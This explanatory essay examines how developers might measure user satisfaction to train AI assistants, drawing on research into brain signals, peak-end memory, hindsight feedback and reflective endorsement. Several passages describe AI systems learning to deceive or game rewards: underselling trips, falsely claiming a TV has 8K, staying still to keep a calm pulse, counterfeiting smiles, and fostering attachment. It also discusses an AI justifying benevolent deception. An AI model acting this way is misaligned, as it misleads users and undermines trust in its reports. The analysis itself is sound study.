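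A machine can still learn from noisy signals if it gets enough of them. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. The reward was 1 minus the estimated probability of an error response, combined with rewards for the task itself. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 percent of attempts. An arm rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions never succeeded, while one with a detailed hand-written reward succeeded in 54 percent. The researchers replayed recordings from 12 people who had earlier watched a robot do unexpected things. Nobody watched the arm as it trained, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with live observers.

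*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring satisfaction itself. Ten people looked at AI-generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. A model predicted their answers from brain activity recorded up to 0.3 seconds before the press, and was right 81 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The researchers asked for each rating twice and dropped the cases where the two answers differed, so they didn't test the model on ratings people were unsure about.

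They then built a system that rewrote the request and generated a new image whenever the model detected dissatisfaction. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, people were satisfied with 65 percent of the first images and 92 percent of the final ones. Zhang and colleagues think the steady improvement from round to round shows that the brain signal was guiding the system. But the signal determined only whether the system tried again, and another AI compared the image with the request to determine what to change. Their main results compare the final images only with the first ones. A system that revised every image without using brain signals might have done as well.

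The model also learned to predict a button press, so at best it reproduces a rating that people could have given by pressing the button themselves. This would be valuable to people who can't press a button or speak. Zhang and colleagues had such users in mind, although all ten participants were healthy. Ana could give the same rating more cheaply with a thumbs up.

Conversation is harder to decode than a series of separate images. Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, trained a detector on two people as they silently judged whether a cursor had moved towards a target. It was right 67 percent of the time for one and 64 percent for the other. When the same people talked to an AI that completed sentences with expected or odd words, the detector's output rose and fell throughout, with no clear response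 to those words. Two people are too few to settle the question, but the failure is plausible because a word can be slightly odd in many ways, while a cursor only moves towards a target or away from it.

Other researchers use functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the scalp to track oxygen in the blood. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) proposed using it to estimate how well a machine is performing, and *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses such estimates to guide a robot's training. Both use brain signals to assess performance, which is narrower than satisfaction.

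The signals closest to everyday use are much simpler. Chang and colleagues recorded mouse movements and gaze while people compared answers from two chatbots. Models given only the text predicted people's preferences 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64 percent. Most of the improvement came from the mouse, partly because people have to scroll to read long answers. Training chatbots on the improved predictions also nearly tripled the gain in answer quality. The signals still depended on page layout, because people looked at different parts of an answer depending on whether it was on the left or the right. Predictions with 64 percent accuracy can be useful in aggregate over a million conversations, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether one person, such as Ana, is pleased.

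### Feelings follow expectations

Even a perfect reading of Ana's feelings would reflect what she had expected as well as what she got. Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked people how happy they were while they gambled for small prizes. Their happiness depended on recent expectations and on *prediction errors*, the differences between results and expectations, rather than on how much they had earned. The pattern held among 18,420 further participants, and the replication database FORRT lists a 2021 study that mostly confirmed it.

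In each round, people chose either a certain amount, C, or a gamble with an average value of E and an actual result of R. The model then gives happiness after round t as:

Happiness(t) = b0 + [sum of γ^(t − j) × (bC × C(j) + bE × E(j) + bP × (R(j) − E(j))) over every round j up to t]

Here b0 is the person's usual happiness, and the other b's are the weights on guaranteed amounts, expectations and prediction errors. C is zero in a round where the person gambles, and E and R are zero in a round where they don't. γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes earlier rounds count less. At γ = 0.5, a result from three rounds ago counts one eighth as much as the latest.

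*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics of depression and anxiety* used this model with an extra term for slow drifts in mood. It explained about two thirds of the variation in people's happiness ratings in three datasets, and a little under half in a group of patients. Prediction errors consistently had a larger weight than expectations. To see why this matters, take the contribution of a single gamble and collect the terms:

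bE × E + bP × (R − E) = bP × R − (bP − bE) × E

Because bP is larger than bE, the last term subtracts more as E rises, so people are happier with a given result if they expected less.

Suppose the same rule applies to travel, with bE at 0.4 and bP at 0.6, and that Ana believes whatever her assistant forecasts.

| What the assistant does | Forecast | Actual value of the trip | Effect on Ana's mood |
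|---|---|---|---|
| Oversells the trip | 8 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Describes it accurately | 6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Undersells it | 4 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Finds a better trip and describes it accurately | 7 | 7 | 2.8 |

Underselling the trip by two points raises her mood as much as finding a trip that is one point better. An assistant trained on mood readings would have a reason to undersell, because that is easier than searching for a better trip.

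The trick has limits. Looking forward to something is pleasant, so a low forecast would make Ana less happy before she leaves, and a developer who also measured her mood before the trip would see the drop. She might turn down a trip that sounds bad, or learn to ignore the forecasts. Gambling for small prizes is also very different from spending nine hours in an airport, so the effect may not carry over.

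Momentary happiness may also be a poor guide to how much is at stake. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task in which the size of a prize was unrelated to the chance of winning it. People's happiness depended on how surprising it was to win or lose, but not on whether the prize was larger or smaller than expected. If that holds outside the laboratory, an unexpected free coffee could raise momentary happiness as much as an unexpected refund.

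### Training a machine to make people smile

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed using expressions of happiness as the basic values of a superintelligent machine. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into more powerful machines, which would learn to do whatever made people happy.

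The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the machine could get the expressions without the happiness. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes an exchange in which he pointed out that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the goal, and so would a drug that made everyone euphoric. The machine would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. Yudkowsky later asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

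Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* called this contradictory, because it assumed a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. In a later reply to Yudkowsky, Hibbard also complained that the examples showed trivial failures of primitive systems, not a general problem. The machine Hibbard had in mind would learn what made each person happy in the long term and give unhappiness more weight than happiness.

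Yudkowsky answered that the machine could detect the difference and still give it no weight. A smiley face differs from an ordinary human smile, but so does the smile of someone with a badly burned face. Training examples that contain neither don't determine which should count, and greater intelligence doesn't settle the question.

Hibbard was right that better recognition would rule out the crudest mannequins, and a developer could add examples of fakes to the training data. The drug is harder to rule out because the people taking it would be real, as would their smiles and pleasure, so even a perfect detector of happiness would score them as happy. Hibbard's emphasis on long-term happiness excludes a drug that wears off or does harm, but not one that works for life, which brings back the dispute over whether pleasant feelings are all that matters. McDuff and Kapoor's car is a small example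 of the same kind of failure, because it kept its predicted pulse calm, as its reward required, by staying still.

### What European law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heartbeats, so it does not stop an employer from using software to analyse the tone of a written complaint.

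*Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) reports that giving an AI tutor information about facial expressions made its replies more empathetic without retraining. A school in the EU that used such a tutor to infer its pupils' emotions would probably violate the ban. Ana's employer could not use her assistant to track her mood on a business trip either. The ban would not normally apply if she booked a holiday for herself, but the Act separately requires whoever uses an emotion-recognition system to tell the people exposed to it.

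## Deciding when to measure

The result depends on when a developer collects the evidence, whatever kind it is. Ana gave her booking a 5 before the trip, her mood averaged 2 while she travelled, and she gave the booking a 3 a week later. Between the two ratings, she experienced a nine-hour layover and then forgot much of what it was like. A developer could report a great success or a mediocre one by choosing the date of the survey, without changing the assistant.

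### Experienced and remembered utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two ways of judging an episode. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the episode feels as it happens, summed over time. *Remembered utility* is the person's later judgement of how good or bad it was as a whole. In the paper's example, a patient with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. The patient gasps at every shock but has forgotten it by the next morning and is as willing to use that toaster as the other, so neither the patient's memory nor choices would reveal the problem.

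To calculate experienced utility, we need a rating for each moment on a scale with a neutral point that counts as zero:

Experienced utility = sum of (feeling at each moment × how long it lasts)

Suppose 3 is neutral on Ana's five-point mood scale, so a 2 counts as −1 per hour. Nine hours of waiting at 2 total −9, and two hours total −2. Her average mood is 2 in both cases, so a developer who averages her reports ignores how long she waited. A fair comparison should also cover the same nine hours. With the 780-dollar flight, Ana would have spent seven of those hours at her destination. If they had felt like a 4, her total would have been −2 plus 7, or 5.

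Kahneman and colleagues show that three assumptions justify adding moments up in this way. Adding a neutral period must not change an episode's value, making a moment better must never make the whole episode worse, and replacing one part of an episode with a better part must always improve the whole. If we accept all three, we can give each level of feeling a value and rank episodes by the sum of these values over time.

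The third assumption is the easiest to dispute, because it implies that order doesn't matter, so a holiday that starts badly and ends well is worth as much as the same days in reverse. The reply is that any effect of order should already show up in the ratings. If Ana is disappointed because her holiday is getting worse, she will report feeling worse at the time. This accounts for feelings, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that an improving life is in itself better than a declining one. Kahneman and colleagues say that we need a separate value judgement to decide where experienced utility is a relevant standard, and they don't claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters.

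### What people remember

A study from the 1990s compared the two kinds of utility in patients having a colonoscopy at a Toronto hospital. The patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain of the procedure. According to Kahneman and colleagues, the average of the discomfort at the worst moment and near the end predicted these later ratings well, with a correlation of 0.67 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This result is called the *peak-end pattern*. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, with an average of 23, but the correlation between duration and the later rating was only 0.03. Psychologists call this *duration neglect*. The doctors' views on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure had taken.

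Two airport waits show an odd consequence of the pattern. Suppose Ana rates her discomfort every hour from 0 to 10.

| | Two-hour wait | Nine-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort in each hour | 4, 6 | 4, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 2 |
| Total discomfort | 10 | 45 |
| Worst hour | 6 | 6 |
| Last hour | 6 | 2 |
| Average of worst and last | 6 | 4 |

The longer wait includes all the discomfort of the shorter one, plus seven more hours of it. If Ana's memory follows the pattern, she will still remember the longer wait as milder. An assistant trained on ratings from the end of the journey would then have a reason to buy her a lounge pass for the last hour instead of looking for a shorter layover.

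People sometimes choose the longer of two painful experiences. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. They also held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half did the longer trial first. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, including 17 of the 21 whose pain had clearly eased towards the end. In a second group, which gave no ratings during the trials, 24 of 37 chose the longer one.

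Kahneman and colleagues call this choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have asked to keep a hand in the water. Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but did not use the information. In related experiments, people who saw descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side nearly always picked the short one, while people who judged such descriptions one at a time tended to follow the peak-end pattern. A developer can apply this by stating the length of the wait in the question or by showing Ana both itineraries together.

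In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested whether a gentler ending would make patients remember the procedure as less unpleasant. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 with the gentler ending and 2.5 without it, and patients later rated their total discomfort at 4.4 and 4.9.

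The trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people remember an experience with more total pain as less painful. The extended procedures lasted only about a minute longer on average, and the patients who had them happened to report slightly less pain throughout. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives roughly the same total for both groups, 97 and 99. The trial does show that the last few minutes of a half-hour procedure can change how patients remember it.

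It also shows that patients remember more than the worst and final moments. They had a fair idea of how intense the pain was throughout the procedure, but largely ignored how long it lasted. Their later ratings correlated more closely with average pain (0.56) than with worst pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33). The correlation with duration was only 0.10, although longer procedures were no less intense and so generally involved more pain in total.

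How far this applies to a trip is less certain. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined the results of many studies and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration, but most of the famous examples are short and unpleasant. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research on whole days, in which people's later ratings followed the time-weighted average of their feelings and depended little on how the day ended. It also cites evidence that the peak-end pattern weakens between three and seven weeks after an event, as people rely more on general knowledge of what such events are like. Ana's verdict on a day of travel may therefore be more accurate than the cold-water experiment suggests, but if the developer asks her after two months, she may describe what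 she thinks of layovers in general.

### Which answer should count

The case for measuring experienced utility is strongest when a service is meant to reduce suffering. The patient felt every minute of pain, and people agree that duration matters when someone points it out. If a hospital used an AI to schedule pain relief and judged it by patients' memories, the AI could score well by easing only the last ten minutes of a bad night.

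Remembered utility is worth measuring because people act on it. In the colonoscopy trial, 64 percent of the patients who ranked the procedure as the least bad on a list of unpleasant experiences came back for another, compared with 45 percent of those who ranked it as the worst. Screening can catch cancer early, so a better memory could be worth an extra minute of mild discomfort. But patients given the gentler ending were only slightly more likely to return (53 percent, compared with 48 percent of the others), and the difference could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' medical histories, the reasons for the examination and what the doctors had found.

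Remembering is also an experience. Kahneman and colleagues count the slide shows and stories after a safari as part of its outcome, so a holiday that someone enjoys remembering for 20 years keeps gaining value over that time. This narrows the gap between the two kinds of utility, because a developer who measured feelings for long enough would also count the pleasure of a good memory.

The objection to judging an experience by memory is that someone else can improve the memory without the person's knowledge. The patients in the trial had agreed to take part, but nobody told them which ending they had received. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* treats prolonging a procedure to improve the patient's memory of it as an ethical question for doctors. A company that arranged pleasant endings to keep customers coming back would have a weaker excuse than a doctor trying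 to prevent cancer.

For bookings, Ana's informed verdict is still the better standard, since a sum of her moods leaves out the money she saved. Her mood reports can help check that verdict. If people regularly rate their trips as acceptable after reporting hours of misery, the developer should find out whether they thought the savings were worth it or had forgotten how bad they felt. Kahneman and colleagues also suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. For Ana, the airline's records can supply the length.

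### Value as predicted and value as it turns out

Ana's immediate rating was a forecast rather than a memory. Liang and colleagues call the value of an outcome as the user predicts it *foresight value*, and contrast it with *hindsight value*, which is based on what happens after the user acts. In simplified form:

Foresight value = sum of (chance the user gives each outcome × value of that outcome)

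Hindsight value = sum of (actual chance of each outcome × value of that outcome)

An AI can raise the first just by changing what the user believes, but to raise the second, it has to improve what the user does.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shop sells one whose resolution the chatbot doesn't know. Four in ten such televisions have 8K. Under the scoring rule from Liang and colleagues' simulations, buying a suitable television at the lowest available price scores 1, buying an unsuitable one scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0.

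| What the chatbot tells the shopper | Chance of 8K, as the shopper sees it | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resolution isn't listed | 40% | Doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |
| It has 8K | 95% | Buys | 0.9 | −0.2 |

If the developer trains the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, the false claim earns more reward, but the honest answer earns more if shoppers rate it after unpacking the television. Training on the earlier ratings strengthens whatever kind of answer raises shoppers' hopes, so the chatbot can learn to make false claims without any intention to deceive.

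Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to bad ones for the sake of training data would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences:

1. A shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A *world model*, which is a model that predicts what would happen next, generates the result, such as whether the product meets the shopper's requirement.
3. A rater who knows both the conversation and the result compares it with a visit to another shop and picks the better service.
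4. The developers train the chatbot on these comparisons, as in ordinary RLHF.

In the experiments, a large language model played the shopper, the world model and the rater. Training one chatbot on immediate feedback raised its rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but shoppers' average true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41 and true utility rose to 0.18.

They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about products whose features were hidden. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is based on these returns.

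| | Ordinary feedback training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The average customer of the first chatbot would have done better to leave the shop without buying anything, which scores 0, but a company that collected only immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots equally good. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight but had no detectable correlation with it for the first, so an immediate rating is more informative when the AI has been honest.

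The experiment tests hindsight only in a narrow sense. Participants learned one fact about a television within a session of about five minutes, rather than living with a disappointing one, and true utility measured success in meeting a requirement the researchers had assigned. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a suitable purchase would not have lost points in the second rating, although the utility score does count the loss. Ana likewise can't learn about the 780-dollar flight from taking her trip.

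### The limits of simulation

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation works even when the world model makes mistakes, because the chatbot can't influence the model's predictions by what it tells the user. They are right that it can't, but it can still steer users towards products that the world model overrates. Suppose the world model predicts that six in ten of the unlisted televisions have 8K, when only four in ten do. The false claim leads to a purchase, which the simulation values at 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2, while an honest answer earns 0. The chatbot would again learn to make the false claim.

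In the experiments, the errors were small enough for the method to work. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with a much smaller one, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. But simulating whether a television has a feature is much easier than predicting how tired Ana will be at a meeting the next morning, and the researchers acknowledge that outcomes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

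The simulated raters are another source of doubt. To check them, Liang and colleagues had 30 people evaluate each of ten scenarios, and the AI's preference matched the majority's every time. The AI also chose the same actions as people in 95 percent of cases. These results are encouraging, but ten scenarios are a small sample. A rater that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still match all ten about 6 percent of the time. Matching the majority also doesn't show that the AI can predict the views of people who disagree with it. An AI that predicts the typical traveller's reaction could be wrong about Ana, who minds waiting more than most.

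Whether the consequences are real or simulated, a developer has to decide how far ahead to look. Liang and colleagues define a user's benefit as a sum in which later consequences count for less, and prove that comparisons reflect the full benefit more closely as the period of hindsight grows. Suppose each day counts for 90 percent as much as the day before. A rating that covers the day of the booking and the following week leaves out 43 percent of the total weight. Extending it to 30 days after the booking reduces that to 4 percent.

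That reassuring result depends on the discount. Kahneman and colleagues give every moment equal weight no matter when it occurs, partly because discounting favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms. On their view, no fixed period is sure to be long enough. The difference hardly matters for a flight, whose effects are mostly over within days, but it matters much more for an AI that someone talks to every day. A longer wait also can't reveal harms that the user never comes to regret.

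### Liking and wanting over a month

People's feelings about an AI they use repeatedly can change even if its behaviour doesn't. Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out or continue it. Although the two usually go together, some gamblers feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less and less.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for such a separation in two trials with 3,534 UK adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 people used it in a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

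The researchers made five versions of the same language model by adjusting its internal activity while it ran. The most relationship-seeking version was warm and humorous, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed an interest in the user. The least relationship-seeking version was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions and to emotional or political topics.

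In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by about 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by 0.19. The study ended too early to show whether the relationship-avoiding versions would eventually be rated more engaging.

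Meanwhile, signs of wanting increased. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call *separation distress*. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose more steeply over the month. Yet people felt less and less understood by the AI. Those who had used the relationship-seeking versions also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

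The rise in distress is harder to interpret than the fall in appeal. Most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Asking whether they were sad that the conversations were over meant something different on the last Friday, because the conversations were then over for good. So the increase may reflect the approaching end as much as an attachment that had been building all month.

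Kirk and colleagues also measured behavior. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent chose to. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of participants in the single-session trial. This fits the idea that attachment grows with use, but the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random. Participants' regular attendance is also not evidence that they wanted to use the AI, since the study paid them wages and a bonus for each completed week.

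The average also hides differences between participants. About 45 percent came to both like and want the AI more, while 23 percent came to want it more but like it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person will fall into the second group.

Using relationship-seeking AI for four weeks had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health, which the researchers measured with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, and the margin of error was small enough to rule out all but slight average effects. People felt better just after talking to the warmer versions, but this improvement shrank over the month. The participants came from the general population, so the results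 don't show whether some vulnerable users gain or lose a great deal.

In the trial, first-day ratings correctly put the warmer versions ahead on engagement, but the lead was almost three times as large as it was by the twentieth session. Ratings of helpfulness were more dependable. They hardly differed between the warmer and colder versions, and did not change reliably over the month. A developer who collects ratings on the first day may therefore be able to rely more on whether users say an answer helped than on how much they say they enjoyed the conversation.

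Waiting a month to collect engagement ratings would correct the exaggeration but still miss the attachment. The moderately relationship-seeking version was the most engaging, and it also produced the strongest attachment and the most demand for future companionship. A company that chose the version users found most engaging, on the first day or the twentieth, would tend to pick the one they found hardest to give up. To notice this, it would have to ask users separately how much they wanted to keep using the AI, and check whether they were any better off.

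### A schedule for Ana's trip

A developer who wants to learn as much as possible from Ana's booking could ask her at five points.

| When | What to ask | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | What she needs, and what price and wait she expects | A baseline that the assistant hasn't influenced | Delays a task that she wants to finish quickly |
| Right after booking | Whether the messages were clear and helpful | Feedback on the conversation while she remembers it | Little effort, but the developer may mistake it for a rating of the trip |
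| During the trip | How she feels, at a few random times | The discomfort that she may later forget | Interruptions, and a record of her moods that the company must protect |
| A week after the trip | How she rates the booking, first with the length of the wait stated and then with the other flights shown | A verdict based on the facts | Fewer replies, and perhaps regret about a flight that she can no longer take |
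| After three months | Whether she still finds the assistant useful, and whether she would miss it | Changes in liking and wanting | A long delay, during which dissatisfied users may have left |

The developer can compare the two ratings Ana gives a week after the trip. If she gives a 3 when she sees only the length of her wait and a 2 when she also sees the 780-dollar flight, the developer can tell how much of her dissatisfaction comes from the trip and how much from the missed alternative. To make this comparison, the developer has to save a record of the flights on sale when the assistant makes the booking. Asking a week later gives Ana more facts, but it doesn't ensure that she thinks them over.

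The mood prompts probably won't bias her later judgment. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* notes that in the early experiments with film clips, people gave similar overall ratings whether or not they had rated their feelings while watching. But those clips lasted two minutes at most, and repeated phone prompts during a nine-hour layover may add to her dissatisfaction.

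Each added survey also reduces the number of people who complete the full set. If 60 percent of users answer each survey, independently of the others, only about 78 of 1,000 will answer all five, and those 78 are likely to be unusually patient or annoyed. The developer could instead send each user one survey chosen at random, which would produce about 120 answers at each point. That is enough to compare averages, but it can't show whether the same person's rating fell from 5 to 3. As a compromise, the developer could ask everyone for the quick rating after booking and pay a small random sample to complete the full schedule.

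Measuring later also has drawbacks. A company that updates its assistant every month will have replaced the version Ana used before she answers the three-month survey. By then, her opinion will also reflect cancelled flights, other trips and other events in her life. If a company can afford only one survey besides the immediate rating, the best choice for a booking assistant is the one a week after the trip, since most of the consequences are known by then and Ana still remembers them. For an AI that people talk to every day, the three-month survey would be the better choice.

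## Asking what a person would endorse on reflection

A week after her trip, Ana knows how long she waited and can see which other flights were on sale, but she may still rush through the survey without thinking about either. *Reflective endorsement* is the approval that people give, or would give, after learning the facts and thinking them over.

One reason to prefer what a person would endorse on reflection to a quick rating is that people make ordinary mistakes. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Fred will be disappointed, and he would have asked for box B if he had known. Ana also lacked information when she gave a 5 to the only flight she had seen.

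### The fully informed adviser

Philosophers call the more demanding informed-desire theories *full-information accounts* of what is good for a person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how they developed through a series of revisions. They came to require that I know the facts about what I desire and about the alternatives, understand those facts, and reason well about how to reach my goals. Even that may not be enough. To choose between two films, I need to know how each would affect me, and I can't fully learn that from any description.

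In an influential version from 1979, the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a person test their desires by bringing the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly. The desires that remain count as rational. Ana would picture the nine hours in the airport and what else she could buy with 160 dollars, and repeat this until her preference stopped changing.

But learning can also change what suits a person, as with the caviar that Griffin would enjoy only after educating his palate. Peter Railton's 1986 version deals with this by treating the informed self as an adviser. On this view, what is good for me is what my informed self would want me to want, given my actual situation. An informed Ana who had acquired a taste for first-class travel could still advise the real Ana, given her salary, to take the $780 flight.

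Shemmer points out that this works only if the adviser wishes the person well. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often because it suits John, and an informed self with different goals could be just as selfish. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to define what is good for someone.

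A developer can accept this circularity, because a useful test doesn't have to define well-being from scratch. Shemmer also sets a more practical requirement, which is that the adviser must be able to justify the advice, at least in principle, to someone the person has good reason to trust. Similarly, an assistant that departs from Ana's request should give a reason that she, or someone she trusts, could check.

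David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good for people should want to improve those desires first. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, its reading would always be correct. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* with an ice-cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we have them cleanse their palate between samples and make sure that toothpaste isn't spoiling the first one. These precautions help the person react to the ice cream as it really is, and we can take them without knowing in advance which flavour the person should prefer. This is a good reply, and it suggests that developers should improve Ana's information about the flights without trying to change her taste in them.

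### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious standard, that a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity should pursue our *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to our own ideals and had spent longer developing together.

Fred's boxes illustrate knowing more. Thinking faster covers solutions that a person would find after another week of thought. Coming closer to our ideals covers desires that we reject in ourselves. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, though he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred, the killing is not part of his volition. Developing together is included because people form their values with other people, so it would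 be unrealistic to predict how each person would develop alone.

The AI would act only where these predictions converge and people's wishes support one another. Yudkowsky names three things that should make it cautious:

- *Spread* is uncertainty about what the person would want.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana after getting one but would complain about not getting one.
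- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

Ana's preference for the 780-dollar flight is only a short distance from her current preferences, because she agrees as soon as she hears about the flight. An AI that concluded she would want to give up flying altogether would be going much further beyond them.

Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong and clear wish of 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60 percent. Yudkowsky also requires more agreement to make things happen than to prevent them. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

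For people helping one another, Yudkowsky recommends far more restraint. They should go no further than their friend would readily agree to, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. Yudkowsky makes an exception for a vastly more powerful AI, because he thinks it would be little better than murder to give Fred a genie that warned him about a fatal wish and then granted it. An assistant that books flights is closer to the friend, because it knows Ana only in part and can ask her.

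Critics doubt that reflection would lead people to agree. In a story by Yudkowsky, religious fundamentalists who are about to complete the first superintelligent AI imagine an atheist building it instead, and the two sides come to accept each other's arguments. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses this story and rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover. *Positive Alignment* also does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

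Another danger is that an AI could use people's hypothetical approval as an excuse. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that if an AI concluded that idealised people would endorse some benevolent deception, coherent extrapolated volition would require the AI to carry it out. The paper proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish can override. With that floor, Ana's assistant couldn't hide the 780-dollar flight on the theory that a wiser Ana would be grateful not to know.

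### Can anyone know enough to judge?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable, and Connie Rosati published related objections a year later. Norlin (1995) explains the central difficulty in a review of Rosati's article. Comparing liquorice ice cream with peach is easy because tasting one doesn't turn you into a different person. Comparing a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness is harder, because you have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either one fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that there might be no settled character left to prefer either.

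If the adviser lived the lives one after another, the order might affect the verdict. Someone may find a modest life drab after a luxurious one, but pleasant if they live it first. Sobel also considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next. *Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of Sobel's argument, points out that this adviser may reach different verdicts at different times, and we would need a way to combine them.

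The reconstruction replies that Sobel's argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake, which is more than we can ask of any method of judging. It also describes two answers from philosophy theses. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can assess a life without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Norlin adds that the objections apply to theories based on knowing everything about one's options, but might not apply to a theory based on everything the person is capable of knowing.

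Norlin's suggestion is enough for flights, because Ana has sat through both long and short layovers and neither changed who she is. The objection is much stronger for an assistant that could change how she spends her evenings for years.

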